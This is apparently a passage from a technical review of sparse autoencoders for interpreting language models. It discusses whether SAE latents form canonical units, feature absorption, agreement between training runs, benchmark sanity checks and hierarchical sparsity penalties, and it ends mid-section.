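In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell these cases apart. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 small's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) at layer 8. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

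Their method, *SAE stitching*, copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. This is possible because an SAE's output is the sum of one contribution per active latent, plus the offset. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and now counts it twice. They call such a latent a *reconstruction latent*, and it fits into the smaller SAE only as a replacement for latents already there.

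The dogs and labradors of the worked example show what this test can and can't detect. Let the small SAE have a single latent with the hedged atom $a + 0.24b$, which leaves a squared error of 0.55 on a labrador. Now copy in the "labrador" latent from an SAE with two latents:

| Larger SAE | What its "labrador" latent adds on a labrador | Error after copying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair, $t=0$ | $b$ | 0.11 | novel |
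| Fully absorbed, $t=1$ | $a+b$ | 1.45 | reconstruction |

Both larger SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, so they contain the same information. The answer depends on how much of the "dog" feature the "labrador" atom has absorbed.

Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classify them by cosine similarity. A latent counts as novel if its atom's cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller SAE is below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after looking at how cosine similarity related to the change in error. This shortcut works reasonably well in the worked example, where the cosine similarity reaches 0.7 at $t \approx 0.6$ and copying the latent stops helping at $t \approx 0.5$.

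Of the 1,536 latents in Leask and colleagues' second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the SAE with 768. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When they compared SAEs of equal size, only 6% of latents were novel, so the extra width probably accounts for most of the 43%.

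They also linked each reconstruction latent in the larger SAE to the latents in the smaller SAE whose atoms it resembles, and swapped each linked group as a whole. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they gradually turned an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288. Adding latents raised L0, and swapping groups almost always lowered it. Across the eight trained SAEs, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 although the width grew 128-fold.

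### Taking atoms apart

Some of the larger SAEs' latents resembled several smaller latents at once. This is what one would expect if a large dictionary had merged "blue" and "square" into "blue square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the atoms of another SAE. Theirs describes each of the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE as a sparse sum of directions from a dictionary of 2,304 *meta-latents*, with four active on average. Some of the decompositions are easy to read:

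| Latent in the large SAE | Meta-latents active on its atom |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, activities and actions |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The letters in the first two rows are what one would expect if these latents had absorbed general "starts with E" and "starts with R" features.

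To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest atom from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that smaller SAEs are incomplete and that larger ones contain latents that are not atomic. They see no width that provides a canonical dictionary and are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, so they advise researchers to choose the width that suits their task.

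The evidence for incompleteness is good, but it concerns the smaller SAEs, so it can't rule out that some larger dictionary is complete. The evidence against atomicity is more open to question. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of the atoms, and the remaining 45% could include a part specific to Einstein, just as a labrador atom may contain $b$ as well as $a$. The wrong answers in the quiz were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to answer correctly. A meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose width and L0 someone had to choose, so there is no more reason to think its meta-latents are atomic than to think the latents they describe are.

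### An unlimited dictionary

Dorrell considers a dictionary of unlimited width. If two atoms are active on one activation, replacing them with a single atom that points from the SAE's offset to that activation lowers the L1 penalty, as in absorption. With unlimited atoms, this can be done for every activation, so there is an optimal dictionary with one atom per activation.

Activations can share an atom if they lie on the same *ray*, a half-line starting at the offset, because one atom can reach them all with different weights. The L1 penalty lowers the best weight by $\lambda/2$, so an activation within that distance of the offset gets a weight of zero and needs no atom. The smallest dictionary that reaches the overall optimum therefore has one atom for every ray that contains an activation further than $\lambda/2$ from the offset.

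For a very small $\lambda$, the best offset is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. In the worked example this is 0, where three quarters of the activations lie. The rest lie on two rays, along $a$ and along $a+b$, so the unlimited dictionary is the fully absorbed one. But if the labrador feature could have weight 1, 2 or 3 while "dog" stayed at 1, labradors would lie on three rays and need three atoms. If the ratio of the two weights varied continuously, almost every labrador would need its own atom.

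Adding latents does not always split atoms. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. But language model activations combine dozens of features at varying strengths, and hardly any two will lie on exactly the same ray. Dorrell's test for when to stop adding atoms requires the residual to be no longer than $\lambda/2$ on every activation, since one badly reconstructed activation is enough for another atom to reduce the loss.

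At the limit, the dictionary would be a lookup table in which every code has at most one non-zero weight, and the atoms would not show what different activations have in common. An L1 penalty therefore provides no natural width at which the atoms match the concepts. Actual SAEs are far from this limit. The widest GPT-2 SAE in the stitching study had 98,304 latents and trained on 300 million tokens, about 3,000 tokens per latent. The limiting result also ignores the limits of the encoder, as does Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents. It shows which way the penalty pushes a growing dictionary, but not how far an SAE of practical size will have moved.

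### The argument for convergence

Peng and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of $M$ true features. The learned dictionary has $m < M$ atoms and may also use at most $K$ at a time, with no L1 penalty. Under their *recovery principle*, a dictionary whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible must contain close approximations of the most common true features. A wider dictionary should then keep these and add rarer ones.

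The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- Any two features must each sometimes occur without the other.
- The weights of the active features must vary freely.
- In both the true and the learned dictionary, no combination of up to $2K$ atoms may come close to cancelling out.

The proof starts with $K$ features that often occur together. Since their weights vary freely, their activations fill a $K$-dimensional region. A learned dictionary could use different atoms in different parts of this region, but the third assumption requires nearby activations to have similar codes, so within some part the same $K$ atoms must represent every activation. Those atoms must span nearly the same subspace as the true features. When two combinations share only one feature, the intersection of their subspaces identifies it, as in the argument for richness of supports.

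How common a feature has to be depends on what the dictionary leaves out. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the $m$-th most common. The theorem guarantees recovery if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the guarantee covers about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. Even with $C=1$, which is too generous, this is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 362 for one of 131,072. The guaranteed part grows in number but shrinks as a share of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak, and in their simulations SAEs recovered a much larger share.

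### Parents that disappear and return

A parent and child violate the first assumption, so Peng and colleagues need a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children. Its recovery condition is similar but uses $T(\lfloor m/3\rfloor)$, because each family takes up three atoms.

For an illustration, suppose that all dogs are either labradors or poodles, equally often, and let $c$ be the direction for what is specific to poodles. Peng and colleagues use pets, cats and dogs in the same way:

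| Atoms available for the family | Atoms learned (before scaling) | Is there a latent that fires on every dog? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2a+b+c$ | Yes |
| 2 | $a+b$, $a+c$ | No |
| 3 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | Yes |

This predicts that the parent's latent will be present in small dictionaries, missing from medium-sized ones and present again in large ones. They call the middle stage *mesoscale feature splitting*. On this view, a mixed atom splits into its components once the dictionary has room for them. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. The 131,072-latent SAE has a separate latent for each.

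The last row of the table does not follow if all weights equal 1, because the atoms $a+b$ and $a+c$ would then reconstruct everything exactly, with one latent per dog, and a third atom would add nothing. A third atom becomes useful when the weights vary separately. Labradors then fill the plane through $a$ and $b$, and poodles fill the plane through $a$ and $c$. Three atoms can cover both planes only if one of them lies along $a$, where the planes meet. Under the theorem, a dictionary can therefore recover the parent even if "dog" never occurs without a breed.

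### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for comparing texts by meaning. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, doubling each time. They raised $k$ with the width, from 32 in the four smallest SAEs to 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest.

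In their first test, an atom *persists* if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of atoms persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. They also compared the Gemini SAEs with others trained from a different random seed or with a higher $k$:

| Width of the smaller SAE | Atoms matched in a second run at the same width | Atoms that persist in all larger SAEs | The same, with the smaller SAE's $k$ raised to 128 |
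|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At 32,768 latents, moving to a wider dictionary lost only slightly more atoms than retraining with a new seed. Atoms of common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Larger SAEs also had more narrow latents than smaller ones but about as many broad ones, which would have disappeared if splitting were the only change.

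The last column of the table fits the theory less well. The theorem uses the same $K$ at every width, but giving the small SAEs the same $k$ as the largest one reduced persistence in five of the six comparisons across the two models.

The next test measured how many atoms dictionaries trained on different texts share. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of directions matched, and the median was 1%. Sparse dictionaries are clearly less tied to a particular dataset than PCA directions are, but some of the training sets overlapped, which may have raised the highest figures.

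Peng and colleagues tested hierarchies using labels for the first one or two letters of words, the country and continent of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, they chose the latent that predicted it best on one part of the data and measured its F1 on the rest. The average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies, so in the widest SAEs, latents for narrow categories had not replaced those for broad ones.

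Some individual parents followed the predicted U-shape. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on four groups of those words:

| Width | $k$ | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on many of the words where the "a" latent did not fire. Their atoms had a substantial component along the largest SAE's direction for "a". This is feature absorption, which had almost disappeared in the largest SAE.

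But $k$ also rose from 32 to 128 between the last two rows. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs a $k$ of 128 too, the U-shape disappeared. They suggest that a tight limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. The result also weakens the evidence for their own prediction, because if the smaller SAEs don't lose the parent, a wider dictionary has nothing to recover. It shows that parents can survive if enough latents may be active, but not that width alone would restore them. In the SAEBench results on language models, absorption also fell as L0 rose, but it increased with width.

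### What counts as the same latent

Both sets of experiments count two atoms as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these matches aren't due to chance. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°, which is too wide to show whether a child's atom has absorbed its parent's direction. In the worked example, the true "labrador" atom $b$ and the fully absorbed atom $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ have a cosine of 0.707, so $b$ matches the absorbed atom and every atom between the two.

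Peng and colleagues also matched latents by how they fire, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. This would not separate the two dictionaries either, because a "dog" latent that fires on every dog and one that fires on every dog except labradors have a correlation of 0.87, and the two "labrador" latents fire identically. Every latent in the true pair would therefore have a match in the absorbed pair on both measures. A persistence of 70% shows that dictionaries of different widths have many similar latents, but it doesn't show which of the equivalent dictionaries was learned at each width.

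The threshold also makes the two studies seem more opposed than they are, because one starts from the smaller dictionary and the other from the larger. The 2,974 Gemini atoms that persist are 73% of a dictionary with 4,096 atoms but only 2.3% of one with 131,072. Leask and colleagues measure how many of the larger SAE's latents are new. A large dictionary can contain most of a small one's latents and still consist mainly of new ones.

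The hierarchical theorem has a similar gap, since it guarantees firing patterns but not the directions of the children's atoms. In simulations with hierarchical data, 92–99% of latents kept their firing patterns in all larger SAEs, but only 61.5% of atoms persisted at the smallest width, 128 latents.

The order was reversed on the Gemini embeddings, where 72.6% of atoms but only 59.7% of firing patterns persisted at 4,096 latents. Absorption could cause this, since it changes when the parent's latent fires but leaves its atom unchanged. The comparison is only suggestive, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 and a correlation threshold of 0.7 are not equally strict, and the search for matching firing patterns was not exhaustive.

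### Two theories about different dictionaries

Dorrell's limit is compatible with the recovery principle. Dorrell uses an L1 penalty and allows the dictionary to have more atoms than there are true features. Peng and colleagues use no L1 penalty and assume fewer atoms than true features, so their theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with spare atoms.

The theorem's assumption that small groups of atoms don't cancel out also excludes one of the main ways real dictionaries might go wrong. In the dictionary with atoms for rain, umbrellas and their combination, adding the first two and subtracting $\sqrt2$ times the third gives exactly zero, which violates the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover dictionaries with a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle", although nothing in standard SAE training prevents them.

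The experiments also used different kinds of activations. Peng and colleagues studied text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text, and they name residual streams as the natural next test. The stitching and meta-SAE results come from residual streams, where each vector belongs to a single token and also carries information the model uses in later computations. Embeddings may contain fewer such features, or the features may be easier to separate.

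Composed latents such as "Einstein" may also result from allowing too few active latents. The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching study had an L0 of about 40, far below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests supported for two other models. If 40 is too low for GPT-2 and produces these composed latents, a meta-SAE trained on the atoms of a less sparse SAE should find fewer of them. If it found just as many, the case against a canonical width would be considerably stronger.

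## Different training runs on the same data

Peng and colleagues had to compare the differences between widths with the differences between runs at the same width, because even a repeat run doesn't reproduce every atom. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the *seed*, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different dictionaries. Their disagreement isn't a reliable measure of how ambiguous the data are, because training can miss the best dictionary, and then runs disagree even if the data determine a unique one.

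### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one component in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the starting weights differed.

The latents of two SAEs have no common order, so Paulo and Belrose pair them with the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They match the decoder atoms and the encoder rows separately. A latent counts as *shared* if it has the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Otherwise it is an *orphan*. The two runs shared 42% of their latents, while two SAEs with 131,072 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

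Further runs keep finding new latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. This share fell as seeds were added, but so slowly that the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and responded to something unrelated. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that often fewer than half of the features recur across seeds, and that rare features vary most.

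Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error, and propose a score called PW-MCC, the average absolute cosine between atoms under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |d_j^\top d'_{\pi(j)}|.$$

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine of about 0.80 between paired latents. This score leaves out the encoder, and a pair with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the total, whereas under Paulo and Belrose's rule it adds nothing. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both an average cosine and the stricter count, so readers can see how the two differ.

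The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If shared atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 and orphans 0.3, a dictionary with 42% shared latents would score 0.57, and a score of 0.80 would require 77% to be shared. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of latents grows. More importantly, Song and colleagues tried several settings for each kind of SAE and chose the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one.

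Training on 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion should have reduced agreement between runs, because agreement keeps improving long after reconstruction seems to have levelled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's.

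Both groups find that frequent latents are more stable. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. The groups got different results when they compared types of SAE. L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's tests on GPT-2, but less stable in Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia, where the L1 SAE had many latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered its average. I don't expect either ranking to hold for every model and setting.

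### What the scores can't detect

If one run learns the true pair from the worked example and another learns the fully absorbed pair, their atoms still match at a cosine threshold of 0.7, as in the comparisons across widths. Comparing the encoders as well doesn't reveal the difference, because the "labrador" rows have the same direction and the "dog" rows, $a$ and $a-b$, have a cosine of 0.707. Paulo and Belrose's rule would count both latents as shared, and PW-MCC would be 0.85. With partial absorption, the measured agreement would be even higher.

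Differences in absorption are therefore unlikely to produce many orphans, at least when the parent and child have similar strengths. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that absorption is the main cause. Disagreement between their runs increased with the number of active latents and decreased with longer training, whereas absorption does the opposite. They found no absorption in their SAEs, but caution that the available test may not suit the component they studied.

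Orphans can also come from the ambiguity that spare latents create. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features, the atoms matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other across runs at only 0.77. Several latents can approximate the same feature well, and each run ends up with a different selection.

The data may also determine the subspace that several latents span but not their individual directions within it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that runs can recover the same subspaces without recovering the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues summarise evidence that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in such subspaces, which suggests that they vary because the choice of directions is ambiguous, not just because of noise.

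### Ties, poor optima and weak encoders

Disagreement between runs can have three causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ties in the objective | Different dictionaries have the same lowest loss | A further assumption or penalty |
| Poor local optima | Training stops at a dictionary with a higher loss than the best one | Better optimisation |
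| A weak encoder | One layer can't compute the best codes, even for a good dictionary | More computation in the encoder |

Tang and colleagues analyse the first two for features so rare that they almost never occur together. The loss is then approximately a sum of separate errors, one per feature. While each feature activates a fixed set of latents, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The loss need not be convex when both change together, and its form changes whenever a latent starts or stops firing on a feature. They therefore call the problem *piecewise biconvex*.

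Ties appear when an SAE has more latents than the data has features, because many combinations of encoder and decoder then reduce the approximate loss to zero. In one demonstration, the SAE reconstructed the data almost perfectly, although its directions matched none of the four true features.

A small example shows how training can stop at a poor optimum. Let $a$ and $b$ be two perpendicular features that occur separately, and let the SAE have two latents but use only one at a time. Suppose the first latent fires on both features and the second never fires. The first latent outputs the midpoint $(a+b)/2$ each time, which leaves a squared error of $\tfrac12$ for each feature. The total error is 1, and neither a small change to the encoder alone nor any change to the decoder alone reduces it. The second latent could remove the error completely, but it receives no training signal because it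 never fires.

Tang and colleagues prove that such a *partial minimum* exists for every division of the features among the latents, provided that an encoder can implement the division and some latent receives at least two features. Training may still escape by changing the encoder and decoder together, so we can't infer from the theorem how often it gets stuck. In an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss, as one would expect if the dead latents had been hindering training.

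Their own remedy is *feature anchoring*, an extra penalty that pulls some of the encoder rows and atoms towards directions chosen in advance. On synthetic data with 1,000 features, a TopK SAE recovered 87.6% of the features with anchoring and 84.9% without it. L1 SAEs recovered none either way. On image embeddings from CLIP, where the target directions were the average embeddings of ImageNet's classes, using 30 anchors raised recovery from 0% to 24%. However, the anchors were themselves 30 of the target directions, and average embeddings may be similar enough for one anchor to match several classes.

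Anchoring can break a tie, but the result depends on the anchors. The average labrador in the worked example is $a+b$, so anchoring on class averages would fix the "labrador" atom at full absorption. Obtaining $b$ would require already knowing to subtract the average of the other dogs.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Two runs can learn the same atoms and still produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues showed this with two pairs of atoms that span the same plane. For inputs in part of that plane, an encoder can switch from one pair to the other without changing the reconstruction.

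To exclude such switches, they require an *approximate restricted isometry*. Take two codes that the SAE actually produces, and let $S$ be the set of atoms active in at least one of them. For every code $z$ that uses only atoms in $S$, the dictionary must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

If $\delta$ is below 1, two different SAE codes can't produce the same activation, for the same reason as under the spark condition. The classical version must hold for every possible combination of atoms, which is infeasible to check. This version only has to hold for combinations that occur, so one can estimate how well it holds and add a penalty for violations to the loss.

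For a set of two atoms with cosine $c$, the penalty is $c^2$. In the worked example this is 0 for the true pair and 0.5 for full absorption, so the penalty favours the true pair even though its supports are not rich enough for Nelson and colleagues' theorem to apply. However, their synthetic data have no hierarchy, so results on them do not show whether the penalty is strong enough to prevent absorption.

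Their *identifiable SAE* starts from TopK, then allows negative weights, then adds the isometry penalty and, in one version, finally replaces the usual encoder with one that revises its code over five steps. The table shows the agreement between runs. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic: cosine of atoms | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine of atoms | Pythia-160M: overlap |
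|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the isometry penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, the encoder is clearly the cause of the low overlap in the second row. When Nelson and colleagues kept those dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that chooses atoms one at a time, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91. The gain from allowing negative weights is less impressive than it looks, because the true weights in these data can be negative and ordinary TopK can't represent them with one latent per feature.

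The results on Pythia are different. Negative weights increased the overlap from roughly 23 to 31 of the 40 active latents, but both later changes reduced it. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four and the least agreement, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in optimisation. Matching pursuit also gave less consistent codes than the SAE's own encoder. A weak encoder can't be the main reason for the disagreement on Pythia if stronger encoders make it worse, although stronger encoders may still be necessary once training works better. The isometry penalty did help on an image model, where it raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59.

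### When training finds neither dictionary

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found neither the true features nor a recognisable mixture of them, whereas the toy experiments in earlier sections ended with one or the other. He followed a protocol from an open problem in Lionel Levine's research agenda, with 256 true features in random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active on one input in 32, except for nested children, which are active on one in 32 of the inputs where their parent is active. The weights vary between 1 and 2.

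Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty, using 20 random starts in each of ten settings. An SAE *recovers* the dictionary if every true feature has its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. It *merges* two features if an atom is close to a mixture of both, as under full absorption. No SAE recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In one setting with half the pairs nested, about 122 of the 256 latents were active on an average input, compared with six true features.

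He calls this outcome the *diffuse phase*. In the setting with the best-aligned atoms, a typical true feature had a cosine of 0.727 with its closest atom, and doubling the training time raised this only to 0.729. A further 3,300 runs with the usual training method, which uses a random sample of the data at each step, also produced no recovery and no merging. The 20 runs in each setting reached nearly the same loss, but many different dictionaries could have that loss.

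These results probably conflict with those from small toy models because the settings differ. Chanin and colleagues' four features were perpendicular in a space of 50 dimensions, so an encoder could read each one without interference. Plascencia's setup has four features per dimension. With six other features active, a reading along one true direction picks up interference of about 0.5, while the weights it should detect start at 1. An encoder that used the true directions as its rows would often fire on absent features and miss present ones. Plascencia's criteria are also strict. In his best setting with 256 latents, 23 features had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.90, and his definition of merging excludes absorption below about $t = 0.48$.

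Nesting can't be the main reason for the failure, because the SAEs also failed when no features were nested. So the experiment doesn't refute the theory of absorption, which describes the best dictionary. These SAEs may never have come close to that dictionary. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample or the course of training caused the failure.

Crowding alone doesn't make recovery impossible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits only the average number of active latents, had atoms that matched just three features with a cosine above 0.8. The SAEs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. Since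 TopK succeeded, the data contained enough information to recover the features, so ambiguity in the data can't explain the other SAEs' failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit also rules out codes as dense as Plascencia's.

When some features were much rarer than others, TopK's recovery rate fell to 43%, and the other three kinds of SAE recovered 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

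### Good scores with random atoms

Nobody can count recovered features in a language model, so researchers rely on benchmark scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on learning the right atoms. In one baseline, they fixed the atoms at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they trained the atoms too, but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

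On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE with fixed random atoms predicted labelled concepts from a single latent as accurately as a fully trained one (0.70 for both). SAEs whose atoms could move slightly had latents almost as easy to describe as the trained ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Two SAEs with random atoms and different seeds would have no similar atoms, because in 2,304 dimensions even the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given atom. A high probing score is therefore no reason to expect another run to find the same latents.

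The baselines did not match trained SAEs on everything. In one comparison, fixed random atoms explained 58% of the variance, atoms that could move slightly explained 79%, and a fully trained SAE explained 85%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not of SAEs in general.

They also suggest that trained atoms may stay close to their starting directions, because small adjustments already remove most of the reconstruction error. This would explain many of Paulo and Belrose's orphans, but it can't be true of the shared latents. Random starting directions are almost perpendicular, so two atoms that match closely across runs must together have moved a long way.

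### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

Song and colleagues treat PW-MCC as a stand-in for recovery of the true features, and in their synthetic tests it was a practical lower bound on recovery. They support this with a theorem that two dictionaries explaining the same data must coincide. However, the theorem holds only if the data include a very large set of codes covering every combination of $k$ atoms. If a child feature never occurs without its parent, many of those combinations are impossible.

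The lower bound also fails in other synthetic data. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with ten different seeds on data with 100 features in 80 dimensions. The atoms of different runs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true features.

Absorption could make runs agree completely and still miss the true features. In the worked example, an L1 penalty would lead every perfectly trained run to the fully absorbed pair. All latents would count as shared, PW-MCC would be 1, and the codes would agree. Better optimisation would make this result more reliable, so getting runs to agree on $a$ and $b$ requires changing the objective or restricting the dictionaries that training may choose.

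## Tree-structured and group sparsity penalties

An L1 penalty treats every latent separately, so it does nothing to keep a parent latent active when its child latent fires. Statisticians have developed penalties that group related weights, and with the right groups, a child latent can fire only if its parent does.

### The group lasso

The simplest of these penalties, the *group lasso*, divides the latents into separate groups and adds up one term per group:

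$$\Omega(z) = \sum_g w_g \|z_g\|_2.$$

Here $z_g$ is the part of the code that belongs to group $g$, $\|z_g\|_2$ is its Euclidean length, and $w_g$ is the group's positive weight in the penalty. If every group has one member and every $w_g$ is 1, the group penalty equals the L1 penalty.

Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011), in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, explain geometrically why the group lasso switches whole groups on or off. Codes with the same L1 norm form a diamond. Solutions tend to land on its corners, which lie on the axes, where some weights are zero. Codes with the same Euclidean length form a sphere, which has no corners. The corresponding surface for the group lasso has corners where a whole group is zero but is round within each group. At a penalty strength of 1, for example, a group with weights (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to length 4, which gives (2.4,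 3.2). A group with weights (0.6, 0.3) has a length below 1 and shrinks to (0, 0).

### A group for each node and its descendants

A hierarchy needs groups that overlap. *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection* (Zhao, Rocha and Yu, 2009) introduced a penalty of this kind for regression. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, then used it to learn dictionaries whose atoms form a tree. Each node of the tree contributes one group, made up of the node and all its descendants. For a parent "dog" with the children "labrador" and "poodle", and with every $w_g$ equal to 1, the penalty is

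$$\Omega(z) = |z_{\text{lab}}| + |z_{\text{poodle}}| + \sqrt{z_{\text{dog}}^2 + z_{\text{lab}}^2 + z_{\text{poodle}}^2}.$$

This is the $\ell_2$ version. The $\ell_\infty$ version replaces the length of each group by its largest absolute weight.

The only group that contains "dog" also contains both breeds. Since the penalty creates zeros by removing whole groups, it can remove "labrador" and keep "dog", but removing "dog" also removes both breeds. So a child's weight can be non-zero only if the weights of all its ancestors are non-zero too.

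Under L1, the penalty rises with $z_{\text{dog}}$ at the same rate from zero onward, so weak evidence for a dog leaves $z_{\text{dog}}$ at zero. Under the tree norm, once "labrador" is active, the square root has zero slope at $z_{\text{dog}} = 0$. A small amount of "dog" then adds almost nothing to the penalty, so even weak evidence gives it a positive weight.

The rule has exceptions. In *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) prove that for continuously distributed data and sufficiently sparse solutions, the zeros almost surely form a union of groups. Other zeros occur only by coincidence, such as when the evidence for the parent is exactly zero. Exceptions are more common in SAEs because their codes cannot be negative, so evidence against the parent also leaves it at zero while the child stays active.

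### Shrinking from the leaves to the root

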